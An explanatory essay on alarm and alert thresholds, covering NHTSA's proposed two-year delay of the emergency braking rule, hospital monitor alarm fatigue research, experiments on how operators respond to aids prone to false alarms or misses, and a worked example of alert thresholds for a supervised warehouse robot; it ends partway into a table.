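On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the compliance deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. Congress left the starting date to the Department of Transportation, as Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* notes, so the department can change it without a new law. The proposal would also clarify how much test speeds may vary and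 add a procedure for checking that a car detects faults in its own braking system.

The agency's stated reason is that current systems had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests of 2025 models. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA. Two years earlier, the agency had cited rapid progress as proof that the 2029 deadline was practical. Both statements can be true, because the earlier progress was measured at 43 mph, while the rule's tests go up to 62 mph and include pedestrians in the dark.

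These results make the carmakers' warning more credible than it was in 2024. If a car can't reliably avoid the dummy with its current sensors and the deadline is close, its maker may have to lower the threshold for braking. With more time, carmakers are more likely to improve the evidence the system uses instead. But the results don't show that false braking has increased, or that it would have increased by 2029.

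Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026). Chase points out that NHTSA itself estimates the rule will save hundreds of lives and prevent thousands of injuries a year. She adds that carmakers had more than five years to prepare and that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. She also finds it odd that the government is delaying the rule while speeding up the approval of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking too.

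Her figure of 90 percent counts all cars with automatic braking, however well it works. Much of that equipment came from a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers in 2016, which required much less than the rule does. They have now met it for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Most buyers will therefore still get automatic braking despite the delay, but they will have to wait for systems good enough to meet the rule. The improvement matters most at high speed and, for pedestrians, at night.

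Chase's argument is stronger on the size of that loss. NHTSA has published an estimate of what better braking would prevent, but still has no estimate of the harm from additional false braking. If the delay is meant to avoid that harm, the agency is giving up the estimated benefit without knowing how much harm it avoids in return. If the delay is only meant to allow for technology that isn't ready, the case for it depends on whether carmakers would have improved faster under the earlier deadline.

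In the new proposal, NHTSA asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it criticized carmakers for not providing in 2024. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's publication in the Federal Register. Besides a count of false activations per million miles, the agency needs the hit rate of the same cars with the same software, how much each false activation slowed the car, and whether another vehicle struck it from behind. The most useful figures would come from the models closest to passing, since they would show whether cars that rarely touch the dummy also brake unnecessarily more often.

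## Hospital monitors: what happens when most alarms need no action

A hospital monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit or the software detects an abnormal rhythm. Unlike an automated car, which acts on its own detections, a monitor can only alert staff, so its value depends on whether somebody comes. Missing a cardiac arrest can kill the patient, while a false alarm means a short walk for a nurse, so the maker of each device has good reason to choose a threshold that triggers the alarm easily. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers purposely give their alarms low specificity, which means a high false alarm rate.

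The cost rule supports that choice for a single device whose alarms a nurse always answers. But nurses work among many devices, and they may respond more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that needed no action. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. If h is the monitor's hit rate and r is the share of its alarms that staff answer in time, then

$$\text{share of emergencies answered in time} = h \times r.$$

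As an invented example, suppose a more lenient threshold raises h, the share of emergencies the monitor detects, from 95 to 99 percent, but the extra false alarms lower r, the share of detected emergencies that staff answer in time, from 90 to 80 percent. The share of all emergencies answered in time then falls from about 86 to 79 percent, even though the monitor detects more of them. How far r actually falls has to be measured, which is harder than it looks.

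### Counting the alarms

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. Their monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

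Four nurse-researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient produced 45 percent of these alarms, so the average is a poor guide to a typical bed. But at least about 80 percent of the other alarms were false, even if all of that patient's were. The study measured the alarms' precision, about 11 percent, but not their hit rate, because the researchers did not check the periods without alarms for emergencies the monitors had missed.

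Many of the false alarms occurred because the software ignored good evidence. Each monitor recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads. In 91 percent of the false alarms for asystole, in which the heart stops beating, a heartbeat was plainly visible in at least one lead. The patient with the most alarms had faint heartbeats in six leads and clear ones in the seventh. Manufacturers often require a fairly strong signal before the software counts a heartbeat, so that it is less likely to mistake other electrical activity for a beat after the heart has stopped. But software that misses weak beats raises false alarms for asystole. Using all seven leads would raise d', so it could remove false alarms without missing more arrests.

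### True alarms that need no action

Better detection would solve only part of the problem, because an alarm can be correct and still need no response. One of the San Francisco patients had a persistent irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. It measured the heart rate correctly, but staff already knew the rate was high.

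Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed patients' rooms in a children's hospital to distinguish valid alarms from actionable ones. They called an alarm valid if it correctly identified the patient's physical state. A valid alarm was also actionable if staff intervened or consulted a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so.

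| Alarms | Number | Valid | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, all | 1,014 | 75.6% | 12.9% |
| Intensive care, heart rate only | 194 | 95.4% | 1.0% |
| General ward, all | 1,431 | 38.9% | 1.0% |
| General ward, heart rate only | 266 | 87.2% | 0% |

A perfect sensor would have removed the invalid alarms, but 83 percent of the remaining alarms in intensive care, and 97 percent on the ward, would still have needed no action. The monitors detected fast heart rates well, but a fast heart rate is a poor sign that a child needs help. Trucks have a similar fault when they brake for overhead signs, which are real but harmless.

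### Do nurses respond more slowly after many alarms?

Bonafide's team used the same videos to measure response times. They recorded 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in a room. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was present, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared that time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

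| Unit | Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within | Response time estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
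| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

In the team's statistical model, responses took three times as long in intensive care, and twice as long on the ward, after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. The median response time on the ward didn't rise steadily with the number of alarms, but the slowest responses got slower. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of new ones went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. A real emergency would do the most damage if its alarm were among these.

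This effect is large, but fatigue may not explain all of it. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were, and a nurse who is busy with another patient will respond late however many alarms have sounded. A nurse may also know that a particular child's sensor keeps slipping, and sensibly finish another task first. That nurse is taking into account the low base rate of real trouble behind the child's alarms, much as Bayes' rule recommends, and is not desensitized.

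Nurses seem to distinguish between alarms. In a later study led by Bonafide, they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times also rose by 15 percent with each hour of the shift, which could reflect any kind of tiredness, not only fatigue from alarms. Bonafide's team suggested that long-term exposure may matter more than the most recent alarms. If so, comparing one two-hour period with another would miss much of the effect.

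A much larger set of alarms shows a far weaker relationship. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Confirmation took one second longer for every 128 additional alarms an hour when the alarm was high-severity, and for about every five when it was low-severity. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, so confirmation times could stay short while attention declines. Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of false alarms because they can hold workload constant.

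### The link to patient harm

The evidence that alarm fatigue harms patients comes mainly from investigations of individual cases. In one case that became public in 2010, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a fatal cardiac arrest, and none of the unit's staff that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, as Drew and colleagues recount. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents.

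Such cases make it very plausible that alarm fatigue kills people. They can't show how often, because investigators don't examine the shifts when staff ignored hundreds of alarms and nobody was harmed. Nor do they count the patients who were saved because a lenient threshold triggered an alarm.

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that questionnaires were the most common way to measure alarm fatigue. Only six of the publications observed behaviour or took direct measurements, and the findings on workload were inconclusive. Questionnaires can show that nurses feel overwhelmed, which matters in itself, but not that they take longer to reach patients.

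### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

Hospitals can usually reduce the number of alarms by widening the limits, waiting a few seconds before sounding an alarm, or setting limits for each patient. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) describes a study of a children's unit in which changing the heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15 percent cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43 percent, with no reported loss of safety. Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors, describes a children's heart unit where alarms fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day over three and a half years, with no increase in safety events. The unit made several changes over that period, so the result does not show which of them worked.

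"No increase in safety events" is weak evidence when such events are rare. In the San Francisco units, six patients had life-threatening episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, in one month. At that rate, a 20-bed unit would have about three such patients in two months. If a new setting caused staff to miss one in ten of them, the unit would still have a roughly 70 percent chance of missing none in those two months.

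Delaying alarms briefly looks promising because many stop by themselves. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. Waiting until the rhythm had lasted 10 seconds would have removed 85 percent of them. That delay would still have caught all 12 episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, which were life-threatening, though slightly later. The researchers considered a 30-second delay too extreme because these patients were in cardiac arrest. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Some of those may have been short because a nurse stepped in, so the figure may overstate how many alarms a delay could safely remove.

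Setting alarm limits for each patient does not always reduce the total number of alarms. Ferreira and colleagues cite one study in which alarms became more frequent afterwards. That could be an improvement if the new limits caught problems that the old ones had missed, but we can't tell from the number of alarms alone.

Reviews of the whole field are less encouraging than the individual successes. In *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses*, Stirner, Rester and colleagues (2026) found 17 studies. Only one was a randomized trial, and it tested a training course. They count twelve studies as reporting less alarm fatigue, but only three of the 17 found a statistically significant reduction. The count of twelve is also generous, because seven of those studies measured possible causes of fatigue, such as alarm numbers or noise, rather than fatigue itself. In another of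 the twelve, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) concluded that new default settings and training were not enough.

Ferreira and colleagues found no large multicentre randomized trials and few studies that measured patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) also found little direct evidence on how well staff kept watch over patients or whether improvements lasted. Hospitals can clearly cut alarms, but nobody has shown with much confidence how many more emergencies they miss or catch as a result.

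The best trial tested a simpler device, the bed or chair alarm that sounds when a patient at risk of falling gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to reduce or eliminate these alarms. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent 2 falls per 1,000 occupied bed days to justify the money, staff time and disturbed sleep they involve. Hospitals rarely state so openly how many missed events they would accept in order to remove an alarm.

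With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit was just within the committee's margin. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 more falls and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Wards often missed their targets for alarm use, which weakens the comparison. The result supports using these alarms more selectively, but it provides little evidence about heart monitors, where a missed event can be fatal within minutes.

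### Machine-learning filters

A filter that screens each alarm before it sounds could in principle remove both false alarms and true ones that need no action. Li, Yue and Nie (2024) reviewed intelligent alarm systems and concluded that they reduce alarms, but that the size of the reduction was uncertain and the systems' accuracy unconfirmed. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues were still calling for prospective tests of AI systems before hospitals adopt them widely.

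Suppose such a filter removed 80 percent of the false rhythm alarms in the San Francisco counts and wrongly removed 1 percent of the true ones. Precision would rise from 11 to 38 percent, but 14 true alarms would be lost in a month. Losing them would do almost no harm if all 14 were brief runs of fast heartbeats, but if one was a cardiac arrest, the patient could die. A filter therefore has to account for what each alarm might mean for the patient as well as how likely it is to be true.

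If engineers label an alarm as needing no action because nobody acted on it, a filter trained on those labels will learn to silence alarms that tired staff wrongly ignored. Bonafide and colleagues avoided this by having reviewers watch the videos and count cases where staff should have acted, but reviewing millions of alarms this way would take far too much work.

### What carries over to robots

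A person supervising many robots from a control room is in much the same position as a nurse. If each of 20 robots sends one needless alert an hour, the supervisor gets one every three minutes, though each robot seems quiet. A needless alert from one robot may also delay the response to all the others. It therefore does more harm than the designer of a single robot would assume, so the threshold for alerting should be higher, and someone has to set it for the whole fleet.

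The distinction between false and nonactionable alarms also applies to robots. If a robot correctly detects a box in its path and can drive around it, an alert to its supervisor is accurate but unnecessary. Better cameras would not reduce such alerts, but sending alerts only when the supervisor can help would.

Alarm fatigue matters much less when a robot acts by itself. Its brakes respond as hard to the thousandth false detection as to the first, and any harm from a false stop is immediate. Human trust matters only where people can override the system or switch it off, or where the system relies on them to take over, as with Tesla's warnings about poor visibility.

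Hospitals also have more time to check an alarm than vehicles do. In the children's intensive care unit, the median response time to an alarm in an unattended room was 3.3 minutes, so waiting 10 seconds for better evidence would add about 5 percent. Uber's one-second hold used up most of the time left before the crash.

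## Experiments on operators whose aids give false alarms or miss things

In laboratory experiments, researchers set how often an aid raises a false alarm or misses something, so they can separate the effect of its errors from the effect of a busy shift. Much of this work comes from aviation and drone control, where one person does several tasks at once and software flags what needs attention.

### Two ways to depend on an alarm

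Operators depend on an alarm both when it sounds and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished these two kinds of dependence in papers from 2001 and 2004. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert sounds, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. For example, a robot supervisor shows compliance by checking a robot's camera at every alert, and reliance by doing paperwork until an alert sounds.

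A rational operator would base each response on a different number. Compliance should depend on precision, the share of alarms that are true. Reliance should depend on the share of silences that are true, which is called the negative predictive value. With base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b h}{b h + (1-b) f}, \qquad \text{negative predictive value} = \frac{(1-b)(1-f)}{(1-b)(1-f) + b(1-h)}.$$

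An operator can always trust the silence of an aid that never misses anything (h = 1), however many false alarms it raises, and the alarms of an aid that never raises a false one (f = 0), however much it misses. Under Meyer's analysis, false alarms should therefore reduce compliance but not reliance, and misses should reduce reliance but not compliance.

If the prediction holds, lowering the threshold makes operators slower to answer alarms but lets them relax between alarms. If false alarms instead worsen how operators respond to both alarms and silence, a low threshold does extra harm that the basic rule leaves out.

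### An experiment with the two extremes

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested the prediction with aids that made only one kind of error. Thirty-two students did two tasks at once on a single screen. They used a joystick to track a target that kept drifting away, and they pressed a key when the value on a gauge left an allowed range. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. It took some mental arithmetic, because a bar showed the thousands, a needle showed the hundreds, and the allowed range changed every 30 seconds.

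After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds. The gauge went out of range in half the trials. Some students had no aid. The others had a synthesized voice that announced failures, with the following record.

| Aid | Failures announced | Failures missed | False alarms | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 |
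| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 |

Both flawed aids were right in 60 percent of trials, and the researchers told students which kind of error to expect. The false-alarm-prone aid was always right when it stayed silent, but 56 percent of its alarms were true. The miss-prone aid's alarms were all true, but it was right 56 percent of the time when it stayed silent. An ideal operator would ignore the gauge until the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alarm, but would keep watching the gauge when using the miss-prone aid.

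| Result | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' sensitivity (d') to failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, announced failures only | | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. Students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alarms as fast as to the perfect aid's, so their compliance was intact. When it gave no alarm, they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95 percent of the failures the aid missed, and their tracking suffered.

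False alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Students took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as they did with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still accepted 35 percent of the false alarms. Overall, they detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students who had no aid.

Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the seconds before any failure or alarm. It averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, compared with 98 to 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The high error with the false-alarm-prone aid was surprising because that aid never missed a failure, so students had no need to look at the gauge until it gave an alarm. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had damaged reliance too. The difference between the two flawed aids was not statistically significant, so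 false alarms hurt tracking about as much as misses did, but not demonstrably more.

### Why false alarms damaged both responses

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the alarms interrupted operators, since the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid in only eight. But an alarm could not have disturbed tracking before it sounded, so the disruption would have to carry over from one trial to the next.

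Another possible explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. An operator who checks the gauge sees at once that an alarm was false, but may not learn of a miss until the trial ends, if at all. Students who noticed frequent, annoying errors could decide that the aid was bad and stop trusting it even when it gave no alarm.

Or students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. The researchers doubt this because responses were slower. That is not a strong objection, since students who had to verify every alarm might have been even slower without looking ahead. When the false-alarm-prone aid was correctly silent, students agreed with it 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for the perfect aid. They seem to have accepted its silence in their final answers while attending more to the gauge.

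These explanations call for different remedies. If students looked ahead because alarms were hard to check, a robot could send a clear picture with each alert, and its supervisor would have less reason to keep watching between alerts. If false alarms had destroyed trust in the whole system, the picture would help less.

The experiment is weaker evidence that false alarms are worse than misses in general. Each group had only eight students, and one was dropped from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. The comparison measured the students' performance without any special penalty for missing a failure, whereas missing a pedestrian is far worse than stopping needlessly. The miss-prone aid missed 80 percent of failures, and the students knew it would. People can compensate for misses they expect, but the operator in the Uber crash had grown used to a system that usually worked.

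### A lower threshold that helped

A smaller change in the threshold had quite different effects in experiments from 2007. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe asked student pilots to do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. An aid that was right about three-quarters of the time warned them of these conflicts. Twelve pilots used an aid that had 10 misses and 10 false alarms in 80 events. Another twelve used one with a lower threshold, which had 4 misses and 16 false alarms.

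The second group did better at both tasks. Their average tracking error was 245, compared with 274 for the first group, and their d' for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89. A mild cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly because earlier alarms were false, added about a second to response times when tracking was easy.

The numbers of errors help explain why this result differs from Dixon's. The lower threshold cut misses by more than half, so pilots had less reason to keep checking the traffic display. Precision fell only from 78 to 72 percent, whereas it was 56 percent in Dixon's false-alarm-prone group. The gauge in Dixon's experiment was also harder to check than a map of nearby aircraft.

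However, the improvement in detection is suspiciously large. The two groups contained different people, and the second aid was slightly better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict time to become clearer, but they acknowledge much of the gain remains unexplained. They also warn against setting thresholds much lower where real conflicts are rare.

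### How accurate must an aid be?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid less than about 70 percent accurate is more likely to harm people's performance than to help it. Their well-known estimate is based on 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people working with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70 percent, with a confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

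Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes instead of significance scores. They found a crossing point of 65 percent, with a confidence interval of 39 to 72 percent, which is too wide to be much use as a design limit. Only two of their 12 studies contained any harmful effects, and without those two there would be no crossing point to estimate. The same research group had run both, with similar tasks.

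Their data also do not show which error is worse for operators. Aids with higher false alarm rates seemed to help less at first, but the relationship reversed after the researchers removed four influential results. Neither relationship was statistically reliable, nor was the one between an aid's precision and its benefit.

A minimum accuracy also means little when the object is rare, because even a warehouse robot that never stops would easily pass the 70 percent test. Rein and colleagues found this problem in a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool passed when they counted as correct all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had not flagged, and failed when they left those pairs out.

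Most experiments also make the target common, which avoids the low precision that Parasuraman and colleagues described for collision warnings. In the cockpit experiments, conflicts made up about half of the events, and the second aid had a hit rate of 91 percent and a false alarm rate of 47 percent. If only one event in a thousand were a conflict, that aid's precision would fall from 72 percent to 0.2 percent. An operator's response to an alarm that is usually true is weak evidence of how the same person would treat one that is true once in 500 times.

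### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

If false alarms make operators slow or careless, the effect should appear among people who hear them every working day. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for it in radar records from five air traffic control facilities. For each of 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close, the team checked whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long that took.

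False alerts made up 47 percent of all alerts. But air traffic controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts and no slower to respond to them, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. "Cry-wolf appeared to be absent," the researchers wrote. Controllers had often responded before the alert appeared.

The most likely explanation for the difference from Dixon's experiment is that the controllers had good evidence of their own. They were following the aircraft on radar, so they often already knew what an alert indicated. Dixon's students had to do arithmetic to find out whether an alarm was true. Precision cannot explain the difference, because it was 53 percent in the field and 56 percent in the laboratory.

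False alerts may also have been less misleading in the field. Rein and colleagues point out that many controllers would watch a pair of aircraft just outside the legal separation distance anyway. An alert about such a pair is technically false but still useful, whereas a false alarm about the students' gauge had no value. Trained controllers also have much stronger reasons to respond than students working for a small bonus.

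Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. False alarms delayed the students by about 1.3 seconds. A delay that short would be hard to detect from an aircraft's change of course, and would usually do little harm because conflict alert systems predict conflicts two to three minutes ahead. In a car, the same delay could determine whether it hits a pedestrian. A comparison of only five facilities could also miss a modest effect, especially if the facilities differed in traffic or staffing.

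The field study did not test the very low precision that is common with rare hazards. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings for en route traffic were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts at a West African control centre judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false over 11 months. That is a precision of 0.6 percent, lower than the warehouse robot's 1.4 percent. Controllers responded calmly when about half their alerts were right, but that gives little reassurance about a system with such low precision.

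### Trust after a miss and after a false alarm

Outside observers usually seem to mind a detector's misses more than its false alarms. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed volunteers images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights supposedly marked the people an AI had detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. In the second of three experiments, 33 volunteers rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

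| What the system did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Found everyone, with no false alarms | 95.1 |
| Highlighted an object that was not a person | 78.8 |
| Missed somebody | 65.3 |
| Missed somebody on the tracks, close to the train | 38.3 |
| Missed somebody well away from the tracks and the train | 80.1 |

Most of the difference in ratings came from how dangerous the situation was. When a person or object was outside the train's path, volunteers rated misses lower than false alarms only if that person or object was close to the train. Müller had told them that the system could not judge danger and only had to find people, but they still took danger into account. This makes sense if they were judging how useful the system would be on a railway, but it could mislead a safety audit of the detector alone. A system that misses many distant people may get good ratings even though the same weakness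 would be deadly if the people were closer.

These ratings are compatible with Dixon's result because the participants' tasks differed. Müller's volunteers could see every error and had no other work, and no train braked because of a false alarm. Dixon's students had to find the errors themselves while doing another job. False alarms can be easier to forgive than misses when reviewing a system, but more exhausting when using it. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* also cites research in which false alarms usually reduced trust less than misses did.

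How much people say they trust an aid is also a weak predictor of whether they follow it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the correlation between participants' trust in an automated aid and how often they followed it was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in compliance. Participants followed the aid in 68 percent of the trials where it was wrong. A company therefore can't find out how many alerts its supervisors answer by asking whether they trust the robots.

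Recent studies of drivers give mixed results about how long errors reduce trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people use a simulated automated car that let them do other things until they had to take over. Trust fell immediately after the automation failed, then recovered fully. But drivers in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* appear to have stopped relying on a warning system altogether. In the first experiment, the system's only errors were missed hazards. When the second added false alarms, participants ignored the warnings whether their overall reliability was high or low.

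That result goes against several earlier studies, in which people responded more when warnings were more reliable. Other simulator studies reviewed in the same paper found similar compliance across different false alarm rates. One found that false alarms could help, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. These drivers were safer after a miss because the warning system had become nearly useless to them, so the finding is a poor argument for false alarms.

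Repeated errors may matter more than a single one. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people worked on construction-style tasks with a robot that was set up to fail and then apologise. After one failure, 90 percent were willing to give it another task, but only 63 percent were after two. The apology made people feel better about the robot but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable. The published figures do not separate false alarms from misses, so it is unclear from them which error makes people less willing to give the robot another task.

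### A threshold that allows for the operator

The basic rule for setting a threshold assumes that a response follows every alarm. To see what happens when it does not, return to the warehouse robot with a d' of 3, a person in the way in one case out of a thousand, and a miss as bad as 1,000 pointless stops. This time the robot cannot stop itself. It alerts a remote supervisor, who stops it or does nothing. If the supervisor answers a share r of the alarms, whether true or false, the average cost per case is

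$$\text{cost} = b \, C_{\text{miss}} (1 - r h) + (1-b) \, C_{\text{FA}} \, r f.$$

The first part is the loss from hitting people because the robot missed them or the supervisor ignored the alarm. The second is the loss from unnecessary stops. An ignored false alarm adds to neither part, although in practice it still distracts the supervisor.

The table compares 1.5, the threshold that previously minimised loss, with a stricter threshold. Each pointless stop counts as a loss of 1. The response rates of 30 and 90 percent are illustrative, not measured.

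| | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People the robot detects | 93% | 69% |
| Precision | 1.4% | 10% |
| Alarms per million cases | 67,700 | 6,900 |
| Cost per case if the supervisor always responds | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Assumed response rate | 30% | 90% |
| People for whom the robot stops | 28% | 62% |
| Cost per case at that response rate | 0.74 | 0.38 |

If the supervisor always responds, the lower threshold is better by more than a factor of two. At the assumed response rates, the higher threshold is better, because the robot stops for more than twice as many people even though it detects fewer.

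Which threshold is better depends on how far the response rate drops at the lower one. In this example, the base rate and the cost ratio cancel, so the cost is very nearly 1 − r(h − f), where r is the response rate, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The threshold with the larger r(h − f) is therefore better. The lower threshold remains better as long as its response rate is at least 79 percent of the higher one's. If supervisors answer 90 percent of alarms at the higher threshold, they must answer at least 71 percent at the lower one for it to remain better.

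The existing experiments don't show whether they would. Dixon's students accepted 93 percent of true alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid and 100 percent from the miss-prone one, a much smaller drop than the one assumed in the example. But more than half of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, compared with one in seventy of the robot's.

The students also did better than they would have by ignoring alarms at random, because they rejected most of the false ones. If the supervisor stopped the robot for 93 percent of true alarms and 35 percent of false ones, the average loss with the lower threshold would be 0.16 per case, about half that of the higher threshold with a supervisor who always responds. So the lower threshold could still be right if the supervisor can check each alarm quickly and has time to do it, which limits how many robots each supervisor can watch.

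A team that deploys robots like this should measure the response rate at several thresholds, separately for true and false alarms. A short trial with frequent staged hazards will overestimate the rate, because frequent hazards raise the alarm's precision. A robot that can stop by itself can also use separate thresholds for acting and alerting. It can brake at a threshold of 1.5, since braking needs no human response, and call the supervisor only on stronger evidence.

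### Alarms that state how likely the danger is

A system can also show its operator how strong the evidence is. A likelihood alarm does this with two or more levels, such as an amber light for a possible hazard and a red one for a probable hazard. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms in 1988, hoping that operators would drop their other work for serious alarms and take less notice of weak ones.

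The early results were encouraging but limited. According to Wickens and Colcombe, likelihood alarms in the 1988 experiment improved performance on the monitored task when the other task was hard, and did not affect the other task. In 2002, St. John and Manes found that graded visual alerts made a search more accurate, but their participants had no other task. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey report that in earlier research, people whose alarm had three levels, including silence, distinguished true from false alerts better than people with an ordinary low-threshold alarm.

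Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from likelihood alerts in their own cockpit experiments. In the first, tracking error was about 7 percent higher with likelihood alerts than with simple ones. In the second, pilots detected conflicts less accurately with likelihood alerts when tracking was hard, and responded more slowly if those alerts were visual.

The graded aid gave pilots a more complicated signal than the simple one but almost no better information. In the first experiment, 81 percent of its strongest alerts were true, compared with 78 percent of the simple alerts. In the second, the figures were 71 and 72 percent. The middle-level alerts were right about half the time, which was little better than guessing because about half of all events were conflicts. These results are a good reason not to add levels for their own sake, but they are a weak test of levels that differ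 sharply in precision.

The warehouse robot could have such levels, with a red alert above a threshold of 2.5 and an amber alert between 1.5 and 2.5. Red alerts would be true 10 percent of the time and amber alerts 0.4 percent. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the supervisor answers 90 percent of red alerts and 30 percent of amber ones.

| Alert design | Response rate | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
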